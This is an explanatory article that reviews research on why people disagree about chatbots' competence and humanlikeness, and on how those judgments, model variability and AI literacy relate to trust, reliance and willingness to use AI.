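# Why people disagree about how competent a chatbot is, and what their judgments predict

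## What people judge when they judge a chatbot

A chatbot is a computer program that answers questions in ordinary language. Today's most widely used chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, run on large language models, which are programs that learn from very large collections of text and then produce text. Users disagree about how capable these systems are and how much they resemble a person. Psychologists and human–computer interaction researchers measure those judgments with questionnaires and experiments, partly because they suspect that people's opinions of a chatbot affect how much they rely on it.

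Suppose Maria and Tom each ask a chatbot whether to repair a twelve-year-old boiler or buy a new one, and both get the same answer, word for word, recommending a new one. Asked to rate the chatbot's capability from 1 to 100, Maria gives it 85 and Tom gives it 30. The answer itself can't explain the gap, but the gap may predict what they do next. Maria may be more likely than Tom to buy a new boiler, even if the advice is bad, and she might also concede more in an argument with the chatbot about politics. But Tom might buy one too, because his house is cold and he can't reach a plumber.

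Maria's 85 measures *perceived competence*, which is how capable a person judges a chatbot to be, whatever its real ability. *Perceived humanlikeness* is a separate judgment of how much the chatbot resembles a human in manner or mind. Psychologists call the habit of attributing human traits to things *anthropomorphism*. The same person can rate a chatbot differently on competence and humanlikeness. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked Americans for a metaphor for AI, and one participant described a "genius friend" who can answer almost anything but has little emotional capacity. This participant thought highly of the system's ability but had a mixed view of its humanlikeness. Two older lines of psychology help to separate these judgments.

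### Thinking and feeling

The standard account of how people see minds comes from *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007). Visitors to a website compared pairs drawn from 13 characters, including a baby, a frog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot named Kismet. Each survey covered one topic, usually one of 18 mental capacities, and visitors marked on a five-point scale which character had more of it. In the planning survey, for example, they judged which character was "more capable of making plans and working toward" goals (*Supporting Online Material for Dimensions of Mind Perception*, 2007). The researchers averaged the answers and ran a factor analysis, which reduces many overlapping ratings to a few underlying dimensions.

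They found two. One, which they named *experience*, covered capacities such as hunger, fear, pain and pleasure. The other, *agency*, covered self-control, memory, planning, communication and thought. People rated God high in agency and low in experience. Research on chatbots uses much the same split under slightly different names. *Intelligence attributions* are ratings of a chatbot's capacity to know, reason, remember and plan, and *experience attributions* are ratings of its capacity to feel things such as happiness or fear.

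Two dimensions may not be the right number. In the 2007 data, the first accounted for 88% of the variation and the second for only 8%, so it is reasonable to think that things simply have more or less mind. Other psychologists have proposed models with one, three or five dimensions. The best reason for keeping two is that they were associated with different moral judgments. Respondents thought characters high in agency deserved more punishment for causing a death, and they were most reluctant to hurt characters high in experience. Consciousness was related almost equally to both dimensions, so if a survey simply asks whether a chatbot is conscious, a "yes" could be mostly about thinking or mostly about feeling.

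Gray and colleagues averaged over respondents and then compared the characters, so their dimensions describe how a typical respondent thinks a frog differs from God. Disagreements about a single chatbot, like Maria and Tom's, could have followed different dimensions, but they seem to follow the same ones. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) found the same split in 20 ratings of ChatGPT alone.

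Researchers' questions differ in ways that the names of the dimensions don't show. Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, had 975 American adults rate 26 entities from 0 to 100. ChatGPT's rating for pleasure and pain was statistically indistinguishable from a rock's. Its agency rating was higher, but none of the 14 AI systems in the study averaged more than 40 for agency, and all scored below an ant. By contrast, ChatGPT averaged 59 out of 100 for intelligence in the ratings collected by Colombatto and colleagues. The difference is probably due to the wording. Ladak and colleagues measured agency with two questions, about making plans and exercising self-control, whereas the intelligence list also included knowing, memory and communication, which are things a chatbot appears to do.

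### Competence and warmth

The other line of work began with how people judge each other. Fiske, Cuddy and Glick (2007) argue in *Universal dimensions of social cognition* that people who meet a stranger need to know whether the stranger means well and can act on those intentions. They call the judgment of intent *warmth*, which includes friendliness, sincerity and trustworthiness, and the judgment of ability *competence*, which includes intelligence, skill and efficacy. People often stereotype a group as high on one and low on the other. In the countries the paper reviews, people tend to see the rich as competent but cold, and the old as warm but not competent.

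Users can see a chatbot in either of these mixed ways. Tom might find its manner pleasant but its advice worthless, while Maria might think it brusque but expert.

Competence in this sense overlaps heavily with agency. Warmth is easy to confuse with experience, but warmth is how the chatbot seems disposed towards the user, while experience is whether it feels anything. A user can find a chatbot's replies kind and still be certain that it feels nothing.

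When people judge individuals rather than groups, their ratings of warmth and competence usually rise together slightly, which psychologists call the halo effect. If the same happens with chatbots, Maria's 85 may partly reflect how much she likes the chatbot. A researcher who measures only perceived competence can't tell how much of her rating comes from liking.

### Ratings, open questions and behaviour

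Most of the evidence comes from rating scales. *Can Robots Earn Our Trust the Same Way Humans Do?* uses a typical set. Participants rated a robot from 1 to 7 on six adjectives for competence (competent, confident, capable, efficient, intelligent, skilful) and five for warmth. The warmth scale normally includes a sixth adjective, "trustworthy", but the researchers dropped it because they measured trustworthiness separately and would have been partly correlating it with itself. They measured humanlikeness with one item, whether the robot "made a humanlike impression". Scales like these are cheap to use and their results are easy to compare, but participants have to rate qualities the researcher chose, such as sincerity, which they may never have considered in a chatbot.

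Open questions avoid that, but researchers then have to score the answers. Cheng and colleagues gathered almost 12,000 completions of the phrase "AI is like" and scored them by computer. For humanlikeness, a language model estimated whether "he" or "she" was more likely than "it" in the participant's sentence. "AI is a teacher" counts as humanlike because "He is a teacher" is more likely than "It is a teacher". For warmth and competence, the program measured how close each metaphor was in meaning to lists of warm and cold, competent and incompetent words. This works tolerably across many answers but can fail badly on single ones. For example, the program scored "It grinds my gears" as warm. The question was also about AI in general, so two participants with different metaphors may have had different products in mind.

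Both methods record what people say. *Trust*, a willingness to depend on the chatbot, is usually measured this way too, with questions such as how much the participant trusts its advice. *Reliance* means acting on the chatbot's output, and researchers measure it by watching what people do. One common measure, which *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) describes, is the *weight of advice*. A participant makes an estimate, sees the advice and makes a final estimate, and the researcher computes

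weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate).

If Tom guesses that a boiler costs £2,000 and the chatbot's estimate is £3,000, he might settle on £2,250. He has then moved a quarter of the way to the chatbot's figure, so his weight of advice is 0.25. For questions with only two possible answers, researchers count how often people switch when the advice contradicts them. Counting how often people agree with the chatbot would not work because, as *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) points out, agreement may only mean that the person already held the same view.

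*Susceptibility to persuasion* is how far a person's opinion moves after talking with the chatbot, compared with a control group of similar people who did not have that conversation. People's stated opinions vary when researchers ask for them twice, and without a control group researchers would mistake that variation for persuasion.

Trust and reliance don't always go together. Raees and Papangelis note that people may trust a system highly without ever checking its advice, and may also have to rely on a system they don't trust. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, found mismatches in both directions among eight graduate students. One called AI "terrible at math" but used it anyway: "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option." Another trusted the teaching assistants but avoided them for fear of bothering them.

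Eight interviews can establish that such people exist but not how common they are, and the students described their reliance rather than demonstrating it. *Advice from artificial intelligence* (Baines, Dalal and colleagues, 2024) separates seeking advice from using it. The student at 2 AM was mainly explaining why he or she turns to AI, whereas the weight of advice captures whether someone accepts what the AI produces.

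### Reading the numbers

An average doesn't show how much people disagree, so researchers also report the *standard deviation*, which measures how far a typical rating is from the average. In the ChatGPT ratings that Colombatto and colleagues collected, the average for intelligence was 59 and the standard deviation was 25. If ratings follow a bell curve, about two thirds of them fall within one standard deviation of the average, here between 34 and 84. Maria's 85 and Tom's 30 are far apart, but each would fall just outside that range, so neither would be unusual.

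A bell curve doesn't always describe the scores well. For experience, the average was 12 and the standard deviation was 19, so one standard deviation below the average would be −7, which is below the scale's minimum of 1. Most people's scores are therefore crowded near the bottom, and a minority are much higher.

A *correlation*, written *r*, describes how closely two measurements go together across people. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that knowing one measurement doesn't help predict the other with a straight line. Squaring the correlation gives the share of *variance explained*, where variance is the square of the standard deviation. A correlation of 0.4 explains 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, or 16% of the variance, and leaves 84% unexplained. "Explained" here doesn't imply that one measurement causes the other.

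How much that 16% helps in predicting which of two people relies more on the chatbot depends on how far apart their ratings are. Suppose that perceived competence and reliance correlate at 0.4 and that both follow a bell curve. Maria's rating is about two standard deviations above Tom's, so there would be roughly a three in four chance that she relies on the chatbot more than he does, compared with one in two if ratings were unrelated to reliance. For two people whose ratings differed by a few points, the prediction would be close to a coin toss.

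Measured correlations between trust and reliance are about this size. Colombatto and colleagues asked participants how much they trusted ChatGPT's advice in general, and recorded how often they switched their answers to match advice labelled as ChatGPT's. The correlation was 0.41. It rose to 0.58, which explains about a third of the variance, when the question was about trust in the advice on that particular task. Stated trust therefore helps predict reliance but is a poor substitute for measuring it directly.

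Some of the shortfall is probably noise. *Reliability* is the consistency with which a test gives the same person the same score, and behavioural tasks tend to be less reliable than questionnaires, according to *Self report and behavioral measures* (2020). Low reliability shrinks the observed correlation, which by the standard formula equals the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If the true correlation is 0.6, the questionnaire's reliability is 0.9 and the task's is 0.5, the observed correlation would be about 0.4. A weak correlation between what people say and what they do may therefore mean that the two really differ, or that the task was too short to measure anyone well.

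### Comparing people and changing the chatbot

A correlation across people shows whether those who rate a chatbot highly also rely on it more, but not whether the rating causes the reliance. Maria may have taken the chatbot's advice last month, found that it worked and then raised her opinion of it. Something else might also affect both, such as *AI literacy*, which is objective knowledge of how AI works, tested with questions that have right answers rather than by asking people how familiar they feel with AI. If Tom knows more about language models than Maria, his knowledge might lower his rating and also make him check the chatbot's answer, even if neither affects the other.

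Experiments deal with this by changing the chatbot. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) instructed a chatbot to display minimal, medium or maximal warmth and competence, in all nine combinations, and had 58 people talk with every version. Going from minimal to maximal competence raised trust by 2.3 points on a seven-point scale, and the same step in warmth raised it by 0.6. Perceived humanlikeness rose with warmth but showed no clear response to competence. Because the researchers set the chatbot's behaviour, they can say that it caused these changes.

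That is good evidence about chatbots but almost none about why Maria and Tom disagree. The analysis gave each participant a separate baseline. This is the right way to isolate the effect of the chatbot's manner, but it also removes the stable differences between generous and harsh raters, which are what we need to study when two people disagree about the same system. Studies that compare chatbots and studies that compare users of the same chatbot can give opposite answers without either being wrong. A more capable chatbot might raise everyone's reliance by the same amount, while among users of any one chatbot, those who think it competent rely on it no more than those who doubt it.

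A third design changes only what people believe. *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020) described the AI collaborator to one group as a "trained professional travel assistant" and to another as a "toddler". Any difference in behaviour between such groups must come from the description. This design comes closest to testing whether an opinion of a chatbot has effects of its own, though an opinion based on one line of text may be weaker than one that Tom has built up over two years of use.

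To learn whether a chatbot is more persuasive to people who rate it highly, a researcher has to measure people's opinions of it beforehand, randomly assign them to talk with it or not, and then compare the effect of talking with it between those who rated it highly and those who did not. This comparison needs far more participants than a test of whether the chatbot persuades anyone.

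## Perceived competence: different users, different systems, different tasks

Maria and Tom disagreed about one answer they had both read, but people who argue about chatbots have usually seen different answers to different questions, often from different systems. If Maria pays for the newest model and Tom tried a free one last year, her rating of 85 and his of 30 could both be fair. So before asking what kind of person thinks highly of chatbots, it helps to know how much of the spread in ratings comes from the people and how much from what they are rating.

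### Splitting a rating into parts

Statisticians treat each rating as a sum:

rating = average + user + system + user-by-system + error

The average covers all users and systems. *User* is how much higher or lower than average one person rates chatbots in general, and *system* is how much higher or lower than average people in general rate one chatbot. *User-by-system* is how much higher or lower a particular person rates a particular chatbot beyond these two effects, perhaps because it is good at the questions that person asks. *Error* is whatever would change if the same person rated the same chatbot again.

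One rating per person can't separate these terms. Suppose Maria gives Assistant A 85 and Tom gives Assistant B 30. The assistants might be equally good and Maria more generous, or Maria and Tom might have identical standards and A might deserve 55 points more. Any mixture of the two explanations would also fit the ratings. Asking another thousand people to rate their own chatbot doesn't solve the problem, because people choose their chatbots, and generous raters may prefer A.

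Now suppose that both of them rate both assistants (all these numbers are invented):

| | Assistant A | Assistant B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | 85 | 65 | 75 |
| Tom | 50 | 30 | 40 |
| Average | 67.5 | 47.5 | 57.5 |

Maria's ratings average 35 points higher than Tom's, and system A averages 20 points higher than system B. Together, these differences account for the original gap of 55 points. The user-by-system term is zero because Maria and Tom both rate A 20 points above B.

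If Tom had given A only 30, Maria would see a difference between the assistants where Tom sees none. That might be a real user-by-system difference, or Tom might have been in a hurry. To find out, a researcher has to ask him again. Psychologists who study taste have the same problem, so *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared* had people rate some images more than once.

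The same reasoning splits up the variance when many people rate many systems. Suppose the ratings have a standard deviation of 25, about what Colombatto and colleagues found for ChatGPT's intelligence, and so a variance of 625. Suppose also that 200 of that comes from users, 150 from systems, 125 from user-by-system differences and 150 from error. Subtracting each system's average removes the system term and leaves 475. One person's ratings of two different systems would then correlate at 200 ÷ 475 = 0.42, because they share only the user term. The same person's ratings of one system on two occasions would correlate at (200 + 125) ÷ 475 = 0.68, because they also share the user-by-system term. Researchers work backwards from the two correlations to estimate the parts.

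The user term is still ambiguous, because someone who rates every chatbot highly may think they are all capable or may just prefer the top end of the scale. *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces* takes the cautious approach of counting only the interaction between rater and voice as personal taste.

Published figures for chatbots cover only part of the variation between users, systems and tasks, and they differ widely. In PRISM, a dataset from 2024, people wrote a prompt, saw up to four answers from models drawn at random from 21, and rated each answer from 1 to 100. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) analyzed these ratings after removing the differences between models, and found that one person's scores for two unrelated models correlated at only 0.14. The shared prompt contributes to that correlation, so a person's general tendency to give high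 or low scores accounted for at most about 14% of the remaining variance. By contrast, when people rated a series of messages written by a language model in *Personality as Relational Infrastructure* (2026), stable differences between people accounted for 61% of the variance in perceived effectiveness and 59% in perceived professionalism, but only 23% in perceived empathy.

Much of the discrepancy probably comes from differences in what people rated. PRISM participants compared answers of very uneven quality side by side, which draws attention to the answers. When messages resemble each other, they give people less to react to, so people's own habits account for more of the variance. Because a share of variance always depends on the range of things people rated, there is no single percentage of disagreement that comes from people.

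The most useful figure for judgments of a single system comes from *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024), in which 911 online participants estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved each of several maths problems. Problem difficulty and participants' background together explained 12.5% of the variance in these estimates. Adding a separate baseline for each participant raised that to 44%, but hundreds of extra baselines will always fit some noise. After a standard correction for this, stable differences between people account for about a quarter of the variance. Some of these differences may have little to do with AI, because people who predicted a random human's answers also differed consistently from each other.

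Different users also seem to prefer different chatbots. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the United States than it did overall, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among those in Africa than it did overall. Another model did well in conversations about controversial subjects but not when people could talk about anything. These rankings are noisy, and groups of 100 people were too small to rank the top ten models reliably.

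### One name, several systems

People who answer a survey about "ChatGPT" are often judging different systems, because the name covers free and paid versions, old and new models, and several ways of using them.

In April 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a former AI leader at OpenAI and Tesla, described on X a "growing gap in understanding of AI capability" between two groups. Axios' *The three realities of AI* summarised the first group as the many people who had tried the free version of ChatGPT at some point and let that experience set their opinion. The second group paid for the latest *agents*, systems that carry out long tasks on a computer, and used them for programming or research. The two groups talk past each other when the first laughs at a chatbot's silly mistakes and the second is astonished by what it can do, because both are describing something real.

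Karpathy's example was ChatGPT's voice mode, which could fail very simple questions while OpenAI's paid coding agent could spend an hour reorganising an entire body of code. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model, of the GPT-4o era. Many users wouldn't guess this, since it is natural to assume that the version that talks is the cleverest.

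Figures on access fit the argument. In July 2026 OpenAI counted more than 50 million paying subscribers among more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users, or about one in 18, according to Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots*. Nearly half of American adults used chatbots, most commonly for basic searches. Anthropic let only a small number of trusted organisations use its more powerful Mythos model, so most people couldn't judge it from experience, even if they were willing to pay.

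But paying can't account for much of the disagreement among ordinary users. Suppose subscribers rate ChatGPT 30 points higher than everyone else, which is a generous figure. With one subscriber in eighteen, the difference between the groups adds 1/18 × 17/18 × 30², or about 47, to the variance, less than 8% of the 625 in the earlier example. Some of the 30 points might not be due to the better model, since people who already think highly of chatbots are more likely to pay for one. Karpathy's argument may explain much of the disagreement between programmers and the public, but little of the disagreement between two free users.

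Users who pay the same amount can also get different systems. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, gives models factual questions and records how often they guess when they lack the answer. If Tom asks for the number of an obscure boiler part, one model may well invent it, while another replies that it can't provide one.

A user who minds wrong answers and one who minds unhelpful answers could rank the same models in opposite orders. A confident guess looks competent until someone checks it, so it isn't obvious whether a user would rate a model that often guesses above one that rarely does. A model that rarely guesses doesn't necessarily know a lot. In the rankings on Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate of guessing, at 1%, while Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 67%.

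Even a single model varies from one attempt to the next. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures this variation with 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The researchers asked 18 models each question six times. From the results, they calculated how often a single try succeeds and how likely a model is to get all sixteen answers right when it tries each of the four variants four times.

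The five best models succeeded on 96% to 98% of single tries, but on average they had only an 86% chance of succeeding on all sixteen tries. The weakest model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, succeeded on 69% of single tries and had a 19% chance of succeeding on all sixteen. All these figures understate how well the models would do in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed. The differences between models are therefore more informative than the success rates themselves. When they failed, Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives 39% of the time, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's, according to one language model's count. A second language model's count gave lower figures but the same order.

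The same figures show how much a first impression depends on luck. If four people put the same question from this set to GPT-6.2 Astra, the most consistent model, the chance that some get a right answer and others a wrong one is about 0.4%. With Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, it is 31%. If each person asked one question and gave one rating, the formula would count this luck as error. The people would experience it as a real difference of opinion, because some saw the chatbot succeed and others saw it fail.

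Settings matter as well, because many models can spend more or less effort on reasoning before they answer. Claude Sonnet 5.5's chance of a perfect sixteen was 35% at low effort and 68% at high effort, a bigger difference than that between many separate models. Two people who both use Claude Sonnet 5.5 could therefore have quite different experiences of it.

### Uneven ability

The formula has no term for the task. If Maria uses a chatbot for programming and Tom asks it to count things in photographs, the difference between those tasks ends up in the user or user-by-system terms and looks like a difference between Maria and Tom.

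Karpathy also argued that chatbots had improved fastest at programming and mathematics, partly because a computer can check the results. If a program passes its tests, developers can automatically reward the model during training, but they can't check advice or an essay that way. Businesses also pay more for technical work, so AI companies concentrate on it. Someone who mainly asks a chatbot for advice may have noticed little change in a year when programmers noticed a great deal.

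Unevenness would cause less trouble if chatbots did badly at the same tasks as people, because users could then guess which tasks those were. Kelly and colleagues found roughly the opposite. They had four people attempt the first question in each group, and the correlation between human and model accuracy across 19 kinds of task was −0.64. People did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were among the models' worst tasks, though people found them very easy. The researchers wrote these questions to trip models up, so the correlation for everyday questions could well be weaker or even positive. Still, the models tested include the best available in November 2026, and their remaining failures are clearly on tasks where people wouldn't expect them.

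More reasoning helps with some tasks much more than others. When Kelly and colleagues turned Gemini 4 Carbon's effort down from high to low, its chance of getting all sixteen right fell from 98% to 55% on mathematical and step-by-step tasks, but only from 70% to 67% on visual ones. So a user who switches to a higher setting may get a chatbot that is much better at mathematics but about as likely to miscount objects in an image.

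### Judging a chatbot from a few answers

People see a few of a chatbot's answers and infer what else it can probably do, so two users with the same model and the same standards can disagree because they happened to ask different questions. How much they disagree depends on how people generalise from the answers they see.

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) measured how seeing a language model answer one question changes people's expectations of how it will answer another. Participants read a question and estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer it correctly. They then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers use the term *human generalization function* for the rule that leads from the observed answer to the new estimate. They collected 18,972 of these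 judgments, on questions from 79 kinds of task.

For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. For example, seeing a model answer a question about a television comedy gives them no reason to revise their view of its arithmetic. To get enough cases where estimates did change, the researchers trained a program to predict which pairs would change them and asked about those pairs more often. The program predicted that a wrong answer had a 46% chance of changing someone's mind about another question, compared with 32% for a right answer. Getting an easy question wrong can therefore lower people's estimate of a chatbot more than getting one right raises it.

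People's inferences about what a model can do can make a more capable model less useful in practice. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a model that can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but fails at basic calculus. A user who sees it solve an advanced problem will reasonably trust it with a basic one and get a wrong answer. A weaker model that can only do arithmetic avoids this problem because the user soon learns to use it only for arithmetic.

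Something like this appeared when the researchers compared eight real models with people's expectations. GPT-4 matched expectations best for users willing to rely on a model whenever it seemed more likely right than wrong, but worst for users who wanted to be 99% sure. Scores for the second group ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the expectations came from the program rather than directly from people. The models also date from 2024 or earlier. The problem in the calculus example doesn't depend on any particular model, but these numbers don't show that today's strongest models are the most misleading.

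Dreyfuss and Raux propose a more specific rule, *human projection*, by which people assume that what is hard for humans is hard for AI. They took 414 multiple-choice problems from international school maths tests and measured the difficulty of each by the share of adults who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82% of the problems, and human difficulty predicted almost nothing about which ones. Participants expected difficulty to matter a lot, giving ChatGPT about a 90% chance of solving the easiest problems and 65% for the hardest. They therefore overestimated it on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones.

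Projection also affects what people learn from a single answer. If someone fails a very easy sum, we conclude that they are bad at maths, but we learn little from their failure on a hard problem. Participants reasoned about ChatGPT in the same way. After seeing it solve one problem, they raised their estimate for a different, difficult problem by about 0.16 points more for every extra point of difficulty in the problem they had seen. The hard and easy problems in that part of the experiment were about 80 points apart, so seeing ChatGPT solve a hard problem rather than an easy one raised estimates by roughly 13 percentage points more. For failures, the effect per point was about half as strong.

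Maria may have watched a chatbot solve a problem she couldn't, while Tom saw it fail to count the letters in a word. If the chatbot were a person, each of them would be drawing a sensible conclusion about its competence.

The effect also appears outside maths and the laboratory. Dreyfuss and Raux took real conversations with Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions, and picked out pairs of answers that parents had rated as equally useless. One answer in each pair was an understandable misreading, like advice on where to install a car seat for someone who had asked which brand to buy. The other was strange, like advice about baby food in reply to the same question. About 450 parents or expectant parents saw answers of each kind. Afterwards, 49% of those who had seen the understandable mistakes chose to receive a link to the chatbot rather than to parenting articles, compared with 39%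 of those who had seen the strange ones. Very few used the chatbot later, 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second.

A follow-up by different researchers, *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), found less evidence that the difficulty of the failed tasks matters. In the study, 577 American adults saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram. The tool failed one, three or five times, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complicated. Participants then bid real money for the chance to use it on new diagrams, earning 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. But people who had seen the tool fail on easy diagrams bid 23 cents on average, and those who had seen it fail on hard ones bid 25, a difference that could easily be chance.

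Easy failures did lower participants' stated expectations of AI more than hard failures did. Projection might therefore affect what people say about a system more than what they do with it, although the Dewey results count against that. Another possible reason is that these participants saw ten results in order of difficulty, so they could see where the tool went wrong. People who have seen only one mistake have to guess what it means. If that is right, strange mistakes harm a chatbot's reputation most among people who have hardly used it.

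### Whether experience corrects the judgment

Tom could presumably form a fairer opinion by using the chatbot more. Dreyfuss and Raux tested this under favourable conditions. Participants decided 60 times whether to give a maths problem to a human or an AI, and learned after each decision whether their choice had succeeded. A colour showed which of two sets the problem came from. Humans did better on the easy set (78% against 66%) and the AI did much better on the hard set (66% against 23%), so the best policy was to give the easy problems to humans and the hard ones to the AI.

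When the AI had a name and a chatty, humanlike presentation, 55% of participants had settled on the best policy by the end, and 34% wanted the AI for everything, apparently because they assumed that anything so good at hard problems must be good at easy ones. When the same AI was presented as a plain "black box", 73% settled on the best policy and only 15% wanted the AI for everything. Each version had fewer than 60 participants, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Participants got far clearer feedback than most chatbot users do, but many still didn't learn the best policy, partly because they saw only the result of the option they had picked. Someone who always chose the AI never found out that a human would have done better.

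Everyday use usually provides no score. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 2,691 participants on small tasks that take less than five minutes without help, such as adding two numbers, finding a spelling mistake or writing a short thank-you message. In one study, 600 people predicted how long the tasks would take with and without an AI chatbot, and 1,001 people were timed doing them one way or the other.

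| | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| With AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Time saved | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

People estimated their own speed well but greatly overestimated how much time the AI would save them. The actual saving was small enough to be due to chance, and on the easier versions of the tasks, using the AI took ten seconds longer than working alone. People expected a smaller saving, about 11 seconds, from the help of another, highly intelligent participant.

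Writing the prompt took 49 of the 86 seconds, even though 41% of prompts were copied from the instructions, so the chatbot's ability wasn't really the problem. People seem to have overlooked the time it takes to ask for an answer. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, which is now an old model, but a better model wouldn't reduce the time spent typing. The result is different for longer tasks. Even among these small tasks, AI help in the experiment in *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) shortened the harder ones by about 26 seconds and made no difference to the easy ones.

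Yu and colleagues then checked whether trying the chatbot would correct the mistake. Some of the 592 people in their last study had to do two tasks with AI, while others did two alone. Everyone then got two easy tasks and could choose whether to use AI. Having used the chatbot made people's judgment slightly worse. Those who had just used it chose it again 44.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% for those who had worked alone, and they were less inclined to agree that working alone was faster.

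That result covers only a few minutes of use, and some participants may have just carried on with what they had been doing. The timer was also hidden, so they never found out how long anything had taken. Results may be better over months of use. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that experienced users attempt harder tasks and succeed more often, as Axios noted. Those users may have learned what the chatbot is good at, or people who did well with it from the start may have been more likely to keep using it.

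## Knowledge of AI: who is impressed and who is willing to use it

In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (2025), Tully, Longoni and Appel ran seven studies and mostly found that people who knew less about AI were more willing to use it, or in the paper's term, more *receptive*. Most people expect the opposite. When the researchers asked 301 people online whether those who know more about AI want to use it more or less, about 64% answered "more" and 17% "less". All 36 executives they surveyed at a European insurance company would have aimed AI products at customers with higher AI literacy.

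### Testing what people know

The researchers used two multiple-choice tests. They wrote the first with advice from data scientists, programmers and ChatGPT. Its 25 questions include what training data is for and where "the cloud" stores data. For the second, they had Claude and ChatGPT write questions on 17 published "competencies" and kept one question for each. Participants had to identify which of four things doesn't use AI (a basic calculator) and how supervised machine learning works (it learns from labelled data).

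Both tests are rough measures of what a chatbot user needs to know. The longer one includes questions on payment-card standards, American health privacy law and where to keep passwords, but neither test has a question about language models inventing facts. Scores on the shorter test correlated at 0.51 with scores on a quiz about history, biology, geography and literature, so the test probably measures general education or skill at tests as well as knowledge of AI.

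### How strong the link is

The correlations below are derived from the test statistics in the paper. A negative correlation means that people who knew less about AI were more willing to use it.

| Who took part | Measure of willingness | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 27 countries | Agreement with four statements about AI | −0.60 |
| 234 undergraduates | Would use a chatbot for writing assignments | −0.23 |
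| 401 online workers | Use of five kinds of AI tool in the past six months | −0.28 |
| 1,006 Americans | Preference for AI over a human on five tasks | −0.32 |
| 1,000 online participants | Agreement with the same four statements | −0.07 |
| 1,099 online workers | Preference for AI over a human on 26 tasks | −0.19 |

The largest correlation is across countries, and it is the least informative. The researchers had no test scores for whole countries, so they used an index of AI talent based on measures such as job titles and programming activity. They compared it with a survey of 19,504 adults conducted in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT. In a country with twice the talent score, about 6 percentage points fewer people agreed with statements such as that AI products "make my life easier". Adjusting for life expectancy, schooling and income reduced the gap to under 4 points. But a country can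 have many AI engineers and a public that knows little about AI, and a pattern across countries may not hold among people within a country.

The other studies compared individuals. The undergraduates saw a report written by ChatGPT and rated how they would use such a tool, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (submit its work unchanged). For each extra correct answer on the literacy test, students' ratings were 0.05 points lower on average. This may be because students who do well on tests need less help with essays, but the researchers couldn't check this because they didn't measure academic ability.

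The study of past use is closer to real behaviour, though it relies on people's memory. The link between lower AI literacy and greater use remained after the researchers accounted for general knowledge, readiness to adopt new technology, desire for autonomy and gender. But it may have little to do with chatbots. In *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, Inouzhe Valdes (2026) reanalysed the same data and separated writing assistants such as ChatGPT from the other tools (image generators, productivity tools, design services and health apps). Each extra standard deviation of AI literacy was associated with 32% lower odds of having used the other tools, but only 6% lower odds of having used writing assistants, a difference that could easily be chance.

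The link may still exist for chatbots. When Inouzhe Valdes used the original paper's control variables instead, people with higher literacy used writing assistants significantly less often. Unlike the result for the other tools, the result for chatbots therefore depends on which other differences between people the analysis controls for.

None of these links would help much to predict what one person will do. If we picked two of the 1,006 Americans at random, the one with the lower test score would be keener on AI about 60% of the time. In the study with the weakest link, the figure would be about 52%.

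### Thinking AI capable without wanting to use it

Tully and colleagues had the 1,000 online participants rate how capable AI is of seven tasks, including writing a news article, composing a song and piloting a plane. People with higher AI literacy rated it as more capable, with a correlation of 0.15, and were less afraid of its effects on humanity, yet they were slightly less receptive to it. Perceived competence therefore can't explain why people who knew less about AI were more receptive to it.

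A follow-up with 203 people and the list of 26 tasks found almost no correlation (0.04) between literacy and perceived capability, though with so few people the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from −0.09 to 0.18. That range includes the earlier result, so the two don't really conflict. So if Tom knows more about language models than Maria, that is unlikely to be why he gave a rating as low as 30.

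Among people who know the same amount about AI, those who think it more competent may well be more willing to use it. When the researchers compared people with similar views of AI's capability and similar fears about it, the link between low AI literacy and receptivity became stronger. We would expect this if knowledgeable people's higher opinion of AI makes them keener to use it, partly hiding whatever else puts them off.

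### Magic and mediation

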